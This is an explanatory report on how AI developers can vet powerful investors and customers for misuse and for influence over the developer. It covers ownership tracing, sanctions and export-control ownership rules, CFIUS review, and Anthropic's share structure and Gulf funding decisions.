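# Due diligence by AI developers on powerful investors and customers

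## What due diligence on investors and customers is, and why AI developers need it

Due diligence is the set of checks a company makes on another party before a deal and, if the deal is ongoing, during it. The term most often refers to a buyer examining a company it plans to acquire, or an investor examining a start-up. An AI developer can run the same checks on parties that bring it money, such as a fund that wants a stake or a customer that wants a very large contract. The developer tries to find out who the other party is, what it wants, and what it could make the developer do once the deal is signed.

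These checks matter most with a powerful party, meaning an investor or customer so large that losing or displeasing it would change what the developer does. A developer can carry on after losing one of ten thousand small customers, but not after losing the company that rents it most of its computing power.

### Where the methods come from

Banks have the most detailed version of due diligence. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the worldwide standard against money laundering. *Recommendation 10* of that standard, as published by the Task Force's Caribbean counterpart (CFATF), requires a bank to identify the customer from reliable, independent documents. The bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the person or state that ultimately owns or controls the customer, even through intermediaries. It must find out what the relationship is for, and then keep checking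 whether the customer's transactions fit what it knows.

A bank that cannot complete these steps must turn the customer away or end the relationship. For riskier customers, it must carry out enhanced due diligence, which may include looking into where the money came from, asking the reasons for particular transactions, and having senior managers approve the relationship. One sign of higher risk is an ownership structure too complicated for the business. The four duties apply even to a one-off transaction of a little over $15,000.

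Export control also covers what happens after the sale. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains that many export rules depend on what the seller knows about the end user, the destination and the end use (what the customer does with the product). Sellers should therefore look for "red flags". In a set of slides, BIS reduces the task to three questions: whether the customer is on a government blacklist, whether the transaction makes sense, and whether there are any red flags. A customer's reluctance to give information is a basic red flag.

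Human-rights checks on buyers are newer and less binding. In 2020 the US State Department published guidance for companies that sell products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. A company should consider whether to make or continue a sale if it finds a risk that the end user will likely misuse the product to violate human rights, according to the guidance as quoted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2020). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills counts eight steps in the guidance and stresses that the guidance creates no obligations under US law.

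AI policy writers took up the banking model early. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government make sure companies renting out computing power know who their customers are. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes both that idea and one in which AI companies check their own users. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has since produced what it describes as the first internationally agreed, government-backed due diligence guidance for AI. According to its abstract, the guidance is meant to help companies deal with AI's adverse impacts.

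### Misuse screening and influence screening

Nearly all of this work is misuse screening, which means checking whether the other party will do harm with what it buys. A developer also needs influence screening, which means checking whether the other party will gain enough power over the developer to block, delay or redirect the developer's own decisions. People confuse the two because both start with finding out who the other party is, but their results can differ completely.

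Two hypothetical customers show the difference between misuse and influence. A three-person firm pays $500 a month and uses the model to write fraudulent emails. This is misuse, but the firm has no influence over the developer, which can close the account without a noticeable loss of revenue. A hospital chain pays $2 billion a year, a fifth of the developer's revenue, and uses the model for billing and appointment letters. It passes misuse screening. But if its executives threaten to leave unless the developer releases a new model before safety testing is finished, the developer's directors have a strong reason to give in that has nothing to do with whether the model is safe.

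A developer that copied the bank rules wholesale would therefore misjudge which customers are risky. CFATF's examples of lower-risk customers include listed companies with disclosure duties, and public administrations or enterprises. That is sensible for money laundering, since the owners are easy to find, but it is nearly the opposite of what is needed for influence. Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia are all listed companies, and a government can be a developer's most powerful customer. The AI proposals have a similar gap. Under Egan and Heim's proposed scheme, the cloud company vets the developer, whereas influence screening needs the developer to vet the cloud company.

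NPSA and NCSC (2023), two UK government security bodies, warn young technology firms about parties that seek commercial, technological or military advantage from their innovations. This warning covers what a partner might take from a firm, but not what a partner might make the firm do, which depends largely on the terms of the deal.

### Shares, votes and board seats

A share is a part of the ownership of a company, with a claim on part of its value. Shares usually come with votes on shareholder decisions, most importantly the choice of directors. The directors make up the board, which appoints the chief executive and approves the biggest decisions. A board seat therefore gives an investor early information and a say in decisions before they are final. In a funding round, a company creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at an agreed price. Rounds are usually named by letter,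 such as Series A and Series B.

Suppose a developer has 80 million shares and sells 20 million new ones to a single fund for $2 billion, or $100 each. At that price, the old shares are worth $8 billion (the "pre-money" valuation). The new cash brings the company's value to $10 billion, and the fund owns a fifth of it. The fund also gets a fifth of the votes if every share has one vote, but none if the developer sells it non-voting shares.

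Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has pulled money and votes a long way apart. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing a US company makes before it sells shares to the public, sets out the classes:

| Class of share | Who has it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors generally, including the public | One per share | Yes |
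| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders set up | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. The company is also a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must consider a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors can turn down profit to serve that purpose, but the law doesn't specify how much, and an investor with leverage can still influence how they weigh the two.

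Investors can gain leverage over a developer through funding terms as well as votes. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reports that Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April 2026, with $10 billion at once and $30 billion only if Anthropic reaches certain milestones. The $30 billion is conditional funding, which an investor pays only if the developer meets a stated condition. Depending on the milestones, it could shape the developer's plans more than a block of votes would.

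### The kinds of powerful party

Some investors in AI developers are strategic investors, which means they also have a business interest in the developer as its supplier, customer or competitor.

- A cloud company wants the developer to rent its data centres and to sell models through its platform. According to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*, Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, which in turn has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.
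- A chip supplier, such as Nvidia, wants steady demand for its chips and would rather the developer did not switch to a rival's.
- A sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund that a state owns, usually wants long-term returns, and its government may also want a place in the industry. Singapore's GIC was a lead investor in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G round, and Nolan lists funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi among the company's backers.
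- Venture funds want the shares to rise and a chance to sell them. They often want a voice as well: Spark Capital gained board representation at Anthropic when it led a $450 million round in 2023.
- A government, as a customer, wants capable systems for its own purposes, some of them military, with as few limits on use as it can get.
- A very large business customer wants low prices and reliable service. It also wants to keep its trade secrets, and Semafor describes growing mistrust among companies that suspect AI developers of learning their business while serving them.

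Most of these are ordinary commercial aims. They become a problem for the developer when the party behind them is too big to refuse.

### Why frontier developers are exposed

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, need sums that few other firms have ever raised. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first institutional round, in 2021, and $65 billion in its Series H, more than five hundred times as much, according to KSL. It then sold 980 million shares to the public at $83 each in November 2026, as ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* puts the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion.

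Few investors can write cheques of that size. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion from three of them: $50 billion from Amazon, and $30 billion each from Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank. The round grew to about $122 billion, so those three account for some 90% of it, according to *曝OpenAI融资再落袋200亿美元，英伟达、软银和亚马逊已出资约90%* (2026), an account of The Information's reporting by the Chinese technology site IT之家. All the other investors together contributed roughly $12 billion. If Amazon had dropped out, OpenAI would have needed another $50 billion, about four times that amount, from investors most of whom had already decided how much to give.

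The money also came in instalments. OpenAI announced the deal in February, and reports that Nvidia and SoftBank had each paid their last $10 billion appeared only in October. Even with no written conditions, a developer waiting months for the rest of its money would rather not annoy its backers. OpenAI has continued to raise money since then, although the latest report, Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), relies on a single source.

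The size of an investor's stake is a poor measure of its influence over a company. OpenAI put its pre-money valuation at $730 billion, so the full $122 billion investment would buy about 14% of the company, and Nvidia's $30 billion would buy about 3.5%. A 3.5% shareholder would cause little concern at most companies, but Nvidia matters because OpenAI also needs its chips.

This exposure is arguably shrinking, at least for Anthropic. A public share sale spreads ownership over many buyers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion before the sale and still had $131 billion of it. A company with that much cash can turn down an investor.

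Anthropic cannot so easily say no to its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, much of which Anthropic must pay for even if its customers use little. At least $389.9 billion of the total goes to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and three of those four either invest in Anthropic or own a company that does. Anthropic's customers, however, can often cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Its cash on hand covers a little over a quarter of the cloud bill, so it has to keep growing to pay the rest. Anthropic's exposure has therefore shifted towards suppliers and large customers more than it has gone away.

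Frontier developers also publish commitments that a funder or buyer may dislike. A usage policy, which sets out what the developer's systems may be used for, can forbid what a customer wants to buy, and a promise to test models before release can delay an investor's returns. Powerful parties can push against these commitments, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic, and critics can quote them against the developer, as they did after Anthropic decided in 2025 to seek Gulf money.

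Investors can put pressure on an AI developer without demanding anything. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wants to look as much like a normal company as possible. This is one commentator's reading, and lawyers write prospectuses to be cautious. If it is right, though, investors as a group changed what the company was willing to say without any of them having to ask, and checks on individual investors would miss that.

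### The order of the checks

The steps below start with identity, because a developer cannot judge an owner's aims without knowing who the owner is. The developer can turn the deal down at any step.

1. Find out who, in the end, owns and controls the other party.
2. Compare that owner's aims with the developer's stated values.
3. Read the rights the deal would grant: votes, board seats, conditions on later payments, and any veto right (a term that lets an investor block a named kind of decision).
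4. Measure dependence, meaning how much harm the developer would suffer if this party withdrew.
5. For a customer, establish the end use and hold it against the usage policy. If the customer is a government, ask as well whether it can regulate or punish the developer.
6. Give the decision to people inside the developer who do not stand to gain from the deal elsewhere.
7. Write the limits into the contract.
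8. Keep checking, for as long as the deal lasts, that the limits hold and that the owner is still the same.

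## Finding out who owns and controls the other party

A developer learns little from the name on a contract, because the company that signs may exist only for that deal, and whoever controls it may do so through several other companies. Tracing ownership means working through those companies one at a time until the developer reaches a person or a state. Suppose that Fund H, a fictional company registered in Singapore eight months ago, offers a developer $3 billion for a stake. The developer would need to go through six steps to find out whose money that is.

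### Step 1: the legal entity

The developer needs the registered name and number, country, address and date of formation of the exact company that would sign. A registry extract and a business licence will show most of this.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists warning signs for chip sellers, including a home address on an order far too big for one person, an office that turns out to be a law firm or a virtual office, and a website whose English version differs suspiciously from the other versions. BIS also tells sellers to check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022, when US controls on advanced chips began.

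The usual way to evade these checks is to set up a new subsidiary with a clean record. The Decoder, an AI news site, cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore serve to get round controls and acquire US technology. Even if all of Fund H's papers are genuine, they prove only that it exists. Plenty of honest investors set up a new company for each deal, so the fund's recent creation is only a reason to check the owners further up the chain.

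### Step 2: the chain to the beneficial owner

Next the developer asks who owns Fund H, and then who owns each of those owners. *Due Diligence Guidance* (2024), which the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center wrote for technology companies, recommends tracing the chain of ownership "all the way up to the ultimate beneficial owner". At each level, the company should ask whether the owner could significantly influence the company or gain access to its intellectual property. The developer gets a signed ownership chart from the fund and compares it with company registries. The search should also extend beyond the chain of owners. A checklist in the US export rules, reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers subsidiaries as well as parent companies.

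The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Protecting U.S. Emerging Technology Companies from Investment by Foreign Threat Actors* (2024) describes how investors hide their identities. They use shell companies with no real business, often offshore, where registries reveal little. They split a holding among several entities run by the same people. They also invest as limited partners, who put money into a fund that someone else manages. Some limited partners are passive, but others gain influence over decisions or access to data. The agency adds that some of these tactics are also legal and routine, so no single one proves that an investor is hiding something.

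Splitting a holding is the hardest of these to spot from percentages. Suppose three funds each own 20% of Fund H, and one government ministry appoints the directors of all three. The state therefore holds a combined 60% and controls Fund H. Pension funds own the other 40% in small stakes. If the developer asks for every owner above 25%, a common cut-off in beneficial-ownership rules, Fund H can truthfully answer that there are none.

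A state can get around a lower cut-off by splitting its stake among more holders. If the cut-off is 10%, it could use seven funds with 9% each and hold 63%. The developer has to group the holders by who controls them before adding up their stakes. That means asking who appoints each holder's directors, where its money comes from and whether the holders have agreed to vote together. Holders that share directors or an address may be under common control.

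Control doesn't always require owning shares, either. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Investee Due Diligence Guidance* (2026), a guide for technology firms on vetting their investors, points out that a government can direct a company through its domestic laws or through outside influence such as party membership. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, lets the country's security agencies require any organisation or individual to provide information or access. The owner of a privately owned fund can therefore be unable to refuse the state's demands.

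### Step 3: sanctions and export lists

The developer can now check the names it has found against government lists. The US Treasury lists sanctioned ("blocked") persons and companies, with whom Americans generally may not deal at all. The Commerce Department's lists, chiefly the Entity List and the Military End-User List, restrict what exporters may send to the listed parties. Addresses are worth checking too, since BIS treats a customer that shares one with a listed party as a red flag.

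An obvious way to get around a sanctions list is to trade through a company that isn't on it. Under the 50 percent rule of OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, a company is also blocked if one or more blocked persons own at least 50% of it in total, directly or indirectly. Indirect ownership means shares held through another company that blocked persons own at least 50% of, so OFAC doesn't multiply the percentages along a chain of companies.

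OFAC applies its 50% ownership threshold one link at a time. Suppose a sanctioned person, X, owns 50% of company A, and A owns 50% of company B. A is blocked because X owns half of it, and B is blocked because A, now a blocked company, owns half of it. B is blocked even though multiplying the two stakes gives X only a 25% interest in it.

| Chain | Stake if multiplied | Blocked under the rule? |
|---|---|---|
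| X owns 50% of A; A owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| Four links of 50% each | 6.25% | Yes |
| X owns 49% of A; A owns 100% of B | 49% | No |

So a 6.25% interest can block a company while a 49% interest does not, provided no other sanctioned person holds shares. The rule is also easily evaded. If X sells 1% of A to an unsanctioned friend, the rule no longer blocks A or B, though X has almost as much influence over them as before. A developer should treat a sanctioned person's 49% stake as a warning, even if the rule permits the deal. It should also check who will sign the contract, because OFAC forbids Americans to enter into a contract that a blocked individual signs, even on behalf of a company that is not blocked.

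Commerce tried to adopt a similar rule for its own lists. In September 2025 BIS issued the "Affiliates Rule", which extended export restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties, individually or together, according to the law firm Skadden's client alert *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). The rule took effect at once and caused trouble for businesses without a ready source of ownership data, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. Six weeks later BIS suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal with China.

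The rule is still suspended. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from November 9, 2026 to January 10, 2027. Until then, BIS uses its older "legally distinct" standard, under which the list-based controls generally apply only to the listed parties themselves (JD Supra, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*). If a listed Chinese company owns 60% of a Singapore subsidiary, the parent's listing does not by itself restrict exports to the subsidiary today. It will from January 11, 2027, unless BIS extends the suspension again. A developer negotiating a deal of several years would be wise to check for listed owners now.

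### Step 4: the source of the money

The people who own the company that runs a fund may not be the people who supplied the fund's money. Fund H's managers, for example, might own all of the company that runs it but have put in almost none of the $3 billion. The developer therefore asks for the names of the limited partners, audited accounts, bank confirmation and any loan agreements. The loan agreements matter because a lender that can call in Fund H's debt can put pressure on the fund.

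When British officials review deals, they consider the source of the funds and whether hostile actors are hiding behind other companies, according to Baker McKenzie's *UK Government issues updated guidance on the use of its powers* (2024). An investor can hide the origin of the money by routing it through an intermediary in the United States or a third country, so that the last transfer comes from a respectable bank account. Besides confirming that transfer, the developer has to ask where the intermediary got the money.

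State money is sometimes simple to trace. A developer can trace a fund such as Abu Dhabi's MGX, whose chair is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, to a government in one or two steps. It is harder to work out what that government wants. The Australian guide lists sovereign wealth funds as a concern only where the home country's laws and politics make interference likely.

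### Step 5: court and press records

Registries show who owns a company, but developers need other sources to learn about the owner's past conduct. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests looking for lawsuits over stolen intellectual property, old versions of the partner's website, press releases about earlier partnerships, and anything that contradicts what the partner has said about itself. Contradictions are probably the most useful of these, because the developer can use them to test the ownership chart it already has.

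The agency's bulletin gives examples of what such a search might turn up. Some US and European firms allege that China-based investors offered them money, obtained confidential data during the investors' due diligence, and then withdrew. One British firm began handing technology to a prospective Chinese buyer in exchange for part of the sale price. The buyer then dropped the takeover, and the firm faced bankruptcy.

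A new company has no record to search, which gives people who want to hide their past another reason to use one. Disputes that end in settlements or private arbitration also leave few traces. The developer should search for the people behind the company, in the languages they do business in, and call firms that have taken their money before.

### Step 6: whether to go deeper

Fund H has no listed owner and no lawsuits. Its majority owner turned out to be a government, which the fund did not reveal on the form. That is enough to justify enhanced due diligence. Other good reasons are an ownership chain that ends at an offshore company with no visible owner, money whose origin nobody will document, and a false statement. The developer might then hire investigators in the owner's home country, require written certification from the fund's directors, and refer the decision to its own board.

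A powerful party probably deserves a deeper check too, even when every owner is respectable.

The Australian guide advises firms to settle their deal-breakers before they look for investors. In one case that seems to support this advice, a start-up received an offer from a venture firm registered offshore, whose partners worked in a third country. A side letter gave the firm access to the start-up's technical plans. The start-up negotiated away the worst terms, then accepted the offer because it needed the money. Another start-up in the guide found a high-risk investor among its existing shareholders and bought the investor out at the market price. A frontier developer could rarely buy out an investor like Fund H, because it may already have spent the fund's $3 billion on chips.

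### Official guidance and official review

Much of this advice comes from Secure Innovation, a joint effort by security agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The agencies released five shared principles in October 2023, and each country has based its own guidance on them, as NZSIS's *Secure Innovation* explains for New Zealand. In the American version, a company vets a partner to confirm its identity, look for "unwanted control or influence", and check whether its aims match the company's own. The agencies recommend vetting all potential investors, suppliers and partners. *Key Considerations* (2024), from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence, adds that firms should limit what prospective investors can see and make one person at board level responsible for the risk.

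Like the UK agencies' warning to young firms, the Australian guide focuses more on theft than on pressure from a known investor, although its checklist includes a question about whether an investor has signalled that it wants to influence strategy. The guide was written with small firms and hostile states in mind. Any of the big American cloud companies would count as a trusted investor under the guide, which describes such investors as independent of foreign governments and says they tend to be open about who owns them and to have their headquarters in a democracy with strong courts.

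The US government also reviews some foreign investments, through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The committee can examine deals that give a foreign party control of a US business. A 2018 law also lets it examine some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. It can review these stakes only if they give the foreign investor something beyond a financial interest, such as a board seat, access to non-public technical information or a part in important decisions.

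According to JD Supra's *Report on U.S. Semiconductor Industry*, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can impose conditions on a deal, recommend that the president block it, or work with the president to force a sale if the parties closed without clearance. A developer that doesn't trace who owns and controls an investor could therefore lose the investor years after spending the investment.

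CFIUS does not examine American investors, ordinary sales contracts, or small stakes that are purely passive. Fund H might well escape review if it bought a few per cent in non-voting shares, with no board seat and no technical access, yet a developer counting on its next $3 billion would still have reason to please it. Britain's review is broader in one respect, because its guidance allows for investigating a British buyer when the target is sensitive, as Baker McKenzie notes. CFIUS looks for threats to national security, and an investor who wants a model released early to bring in revenue is not obviously one. Clearance from CFIUS is therefore not evidence that the developer will stay in charge of its own safety decisions.

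### Ownership rules for computing power and for models

Rules on customers have moved more slowly than rules on investors. When Egan and Heim proposed customer checks by cloud companies in 2023, US providers had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI computing power. Egan and Heim wanted providers to keep records on customers who used more than a set amount of computing power and to report high-risk ones to the government. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because cloud access, unlike an exported chip, can be withdrawn at any time.

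A different, binding version came in November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to check whether their customers are directly or indirectly owned by parties in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of those places. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on November 19 and that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Developers that rent computing power abroad can therefore expect the data centre's operator to ask who owns them.

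None of this determines who may use a finished model. BIS has long held that letting a foreigner run software on a US server is not an export if the user cannot download it, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new rule only narrows that position. Treasury sanctions still apply to such services, but a developer can often legally sell access to an unsanctioned Chinese-owned company.

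In September 2025, Anthropic barred organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of places where it does not offer its products, wherever those organisations operate. Under Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the ban covers any business "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly", by firms headquartered in those places. A commentator in Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company. The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the firms it could affect.

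Anthropic gave two main reasons. Companies controlled by authoritarian states may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their employees would prefer not to. They could also use Claude to build tools for an adversary's military, or to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Firms had been getting around the earlier regional ban through subsidiaries in other countries.

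The ownership tests now in use differ in ways that decide real cases:

| Test | Where the line falls | Whose ownership counts | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury's 50 percent rule | 50% or more | Sanctioned persons, added together | In force |
| Commerce's Affiliates Rule | 50% or more | Listed parties, added together | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |
| Commerce's remote-access rule | No percentage: location of headquarters | The customer or its ultimate parent | In force |
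| Anthropic's customer rule | More than 50%, or control by other means | Companies from unsupported regions | Company policy |

A rule that applies at 50% ownership or more would cover a joint venture in which a Chinese company holds exactly half. Anthropic's threshold would not, because it requires more than 50%, but Anthropic could still refuse the venture under its broader wording about control.

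One objection to Anthropic's rule is that it shuts out harmless firms. A design studio in Lisbon with a 60% owner in Shanghai, using Claude to write furniture catalogues, loses access just as a defence contractor would. Anthropic's argument about legal compulsion is weak here, because the studio has little that an intelligence service would want. Its argument about distillation is stronger, because any account can collect a model's outputs, and an ordinary business can be used to hide this.

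A determined firm could also get round the rule by selling shares until its stake drops to 50%, putting the company in the name of a friendly individual, or having somebody else open the account. The wording on control covers some of these cases in principle, but Anthropic can apply it only if it can find out about arrangements that appear on no register. Anthropic did not explain in the announcement how it would check ownership.

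Enforcement is likely to vary with customer size. Tracing the owners of an account worth $500 a month would cost more than the account brings in, so for small customers Anthropic must rely mostly on what they declare and how they behave. For a contract worth hundreds of millions, a few weeks of investigators' time costs little by comparison, and customers of that size are the ones that could gain power over the company.

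## Comparing the other party's aims with the developer's stated values

The developer has traced Fund H's ownership to a government. It now has to find out whether that government wants anything the developer has publicly said it opposes. Companies often judge this by instinct, and they tend to become more lenient as their need for money grows. Comparing the government's aims with the developer's stated values in writing makes that leniency easier to notice.

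### How to make the comparison

The developer should first list its published commitments, quoting and dating each one, and mark which are legally binding. For example, the law requires Anthropic's directors to weigh the company's public purpose. An essay by the chief executive is not legally binding, but readers will still hold the company to it.

A second list covers what the other party says it wants, what else it owns and how it has behaved. For a state fund, this includes the state's conduct. A fund's other holdings are often more informative than its mission statement, because they show where it has put its money.

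The developer then marks each point where the deal would help the other party do something the developer opposes, or give that party a way to pressure the developer into dropping a commitment. The same point can raise both problems.

| Kind of collision | Question to ask | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Would customers, staff or lawmakers see the developer as inconsistent? | Announcing the deal and explaining it |
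| Enrichment | Would a party the developer condemns grow richer? | A smaller stake, or a refusal |
| Pressure on decisions | Could the party get the developer to act differently? | Fewer rights, and other sources of money |

Suppose Fund H's government jails journalists, while the developer's usage policy forbids using its models to track them. If the fund buys 1% of the company without votes, the developer looks inconsistent and the government may make a profit, but the fund cannot change the policy. If Fund H then hints that it might invest another $3 billion next year, the developer has a reason to treat its government leniently. Withholding votes from the fund doesn't remove that incentive or prevent the government from profiting.

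### 2024: the FTX shares

Anthropic's dealings with Gulf money began in 2024, when the bankruptcy estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold some of its Anthropic shares. FTX owned roughly 8% of Anthropic when it went bankrupt, and the estate sold two-thirds of that stake to about two dozen buyers for a little under $900 million. The biggest buyer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *FTX sells majority of its shares in AI startup Anthropic*, was ATIC Third International Investment Company, an Abu Dhabi government fund. It paid $500 million for 16.7 million shares, or $30 each. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* links ATIC to Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's main state investors.

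Anthropic ruled out Saudi money that year on national-security grounds, according to a CNBC report cited in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025). Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi would have been hard to distinguish on human-rights grounds, since voters can't remove the ruler in either. National security might be a reason to treat them differently, but only if Saudi Arabia posed some risk that Abu Dhabi didn't, and outsiders can't check that from the words "national security" alone.

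The $500 million went to the FTX estate, so Anthropic got no new capital from a sale that may have greatly enriched Abu Dhabi. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, bought $50 million of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values them at about $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. If ATIC kept its shares and they rose as much, its $500 million has become about $30 billion. The price a state pays is therefore a poor guide to how much it will gain, because early investors gain more the better the developer does, even if the developer condemns them.

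### July 2025: the memo

*Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to staff on Slack on July 20, 2025, that the company would seek investment from Gulf states. WIRED obtained the message. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* identifies the states as the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. It also quotes Amodei's earlier view that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

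Put in order, the memo's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Staying at the frontier takes enormous sums, and the Middle East has $100 billion or more to invest. Without access to it, staying there is substantially harder.
2. An investor with a "purely financial" stake gets no leverage over the company.
3. Building data centres in authoritarian states is dangerous in a way that taking their money is not.
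4. Rivals already take Gulf money, because the US failed to prevent a race to the bottom, so a company that holds back alone only puts itself at a disadvantage.

Amodei concluded that Anthropic should accept narrow, purely financial investments. He admitted that this would enrich "dictators" and called that a real downside, but said a business could hardly run on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

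Tangermann reports in *Leaked Slack Messages* that Amodei predicted a "comms headache" and complained that the media always look for hypocrisy and understand little of the substance. Tangermann objects to the deal on human-rights grounds, contrasting Anthropic's statement that the "constitution" it wrote for Claude draws on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with the record of the Emirates' royal family, which includes detaining prisoners of conscience and torturing immigrant workers.

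A worksheet for the decision might have looked like this:

| What Anthropic or Amodei had said | What the funds want, or what their states do | Kind of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies should set the terms for powerful AI | The funds' owners are monarchies seeking a place in the industry | Reputational, and pressure if they gain a say |
| Claude should follow principles based on universal human rights | Critics accuse the Emirates of detaining dissidents and torturing migrants | Reputational and enrichment |
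| Authoritarian governments should not get key AI hardware | Abu Dhabi's funds finance data centres | Pressure, if a fund makes a data centre the price of its money |
| Anthropic develops AI for humanity's long-term benefit | The funds want high returns | Pressure, though no more than from other investors |

The last row matters because critics sometimes blame Gulf money for a problem that any investor seeking a higher share price would cause, including an Ontario pension fund.

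### 2026: the investments and the criticism

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX, the Abu Dhabi fund, already had a stake in Anthropic when it co-led the $30 billion Series G in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) also named the Qatar Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, among the round's significant investors.

Both funds invested again in May, in the $65 billion Series H. Varghese reports MGX's investment, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports Qatar's. Four American investment firms led the round, according to the announcement in GIC (2026). MGX then bought more shares in Anthropic's public offering in November.

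The sharpest criticism came between the May round and the offering. In May, Anthropic had published a policy paper arguing that the US and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) objected that the paper did not mention that Abu Dhabi, itself an authoritarian monarchy, owns part of Anthropic. Biddle accused the company of a double standard and said that it seldom acknowledges this ownership in public.

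The point about disclosure is about half right. Anthropic named MGX and the Qatari fund when it announced the February round, but it listed them among nearly forty investors and didn't say that Abu Dhabi's government backs MGX.

Anthropic could answer the charge of a double standard by saying that the paper is about which countries lead in developing AI, and that a minority shareholder with no say over the models doesn't lead their development. This answer works only if premise 2 is true. It also doesn't address enrichment, because Abu Dhabi can profit from Claude without having any say over it.

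### What refusing would have cost

When Amodei wrote the memo, the first premise looked reasonable. Anthropic's most recent round had raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, according to KSL's list of its investors, so the Gulf's $100 billion was more than the company was worth. But Anthropic could never have used most of it. If it had sold $100 billion of new shares at that price, the buyers would have owned about 62% of the company. The important questions were how much Gulf money Anthropic would actually take and whether anybody else would have supplied it.

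By February 2026, the amount MGX was considering investing in Anthropic seems to have been small. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was in talks to provide hundreds of millions of dollars. Even $900 million would have been 3% of the $30 billion round that Anthropic announced two days later. Bloomberg's sources had expected a round of more than $20 billion, so other investors were evidently willing to invest a lot.

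A refusal might still have lowered the price Anthropic got for its shares, because more bidders usually push a price up. The $30 billion bought 7.9% of a company worth $380 billion including the new cash. Suppose that turning away every Gulf fund had cut the value before the new money by a tenth, from $350 billion to $315 billion. The same $30 billion would then have bought 8.7%. Existing shareholders would have given up an extra 0.8 percentage points, worth about $3 billion at the actual valuation. That is a large sum to give up for a principle, but Anthropic would have survived the loss. The 10% drop is also probably an overestimate, since MGX was offering 3% of the money.

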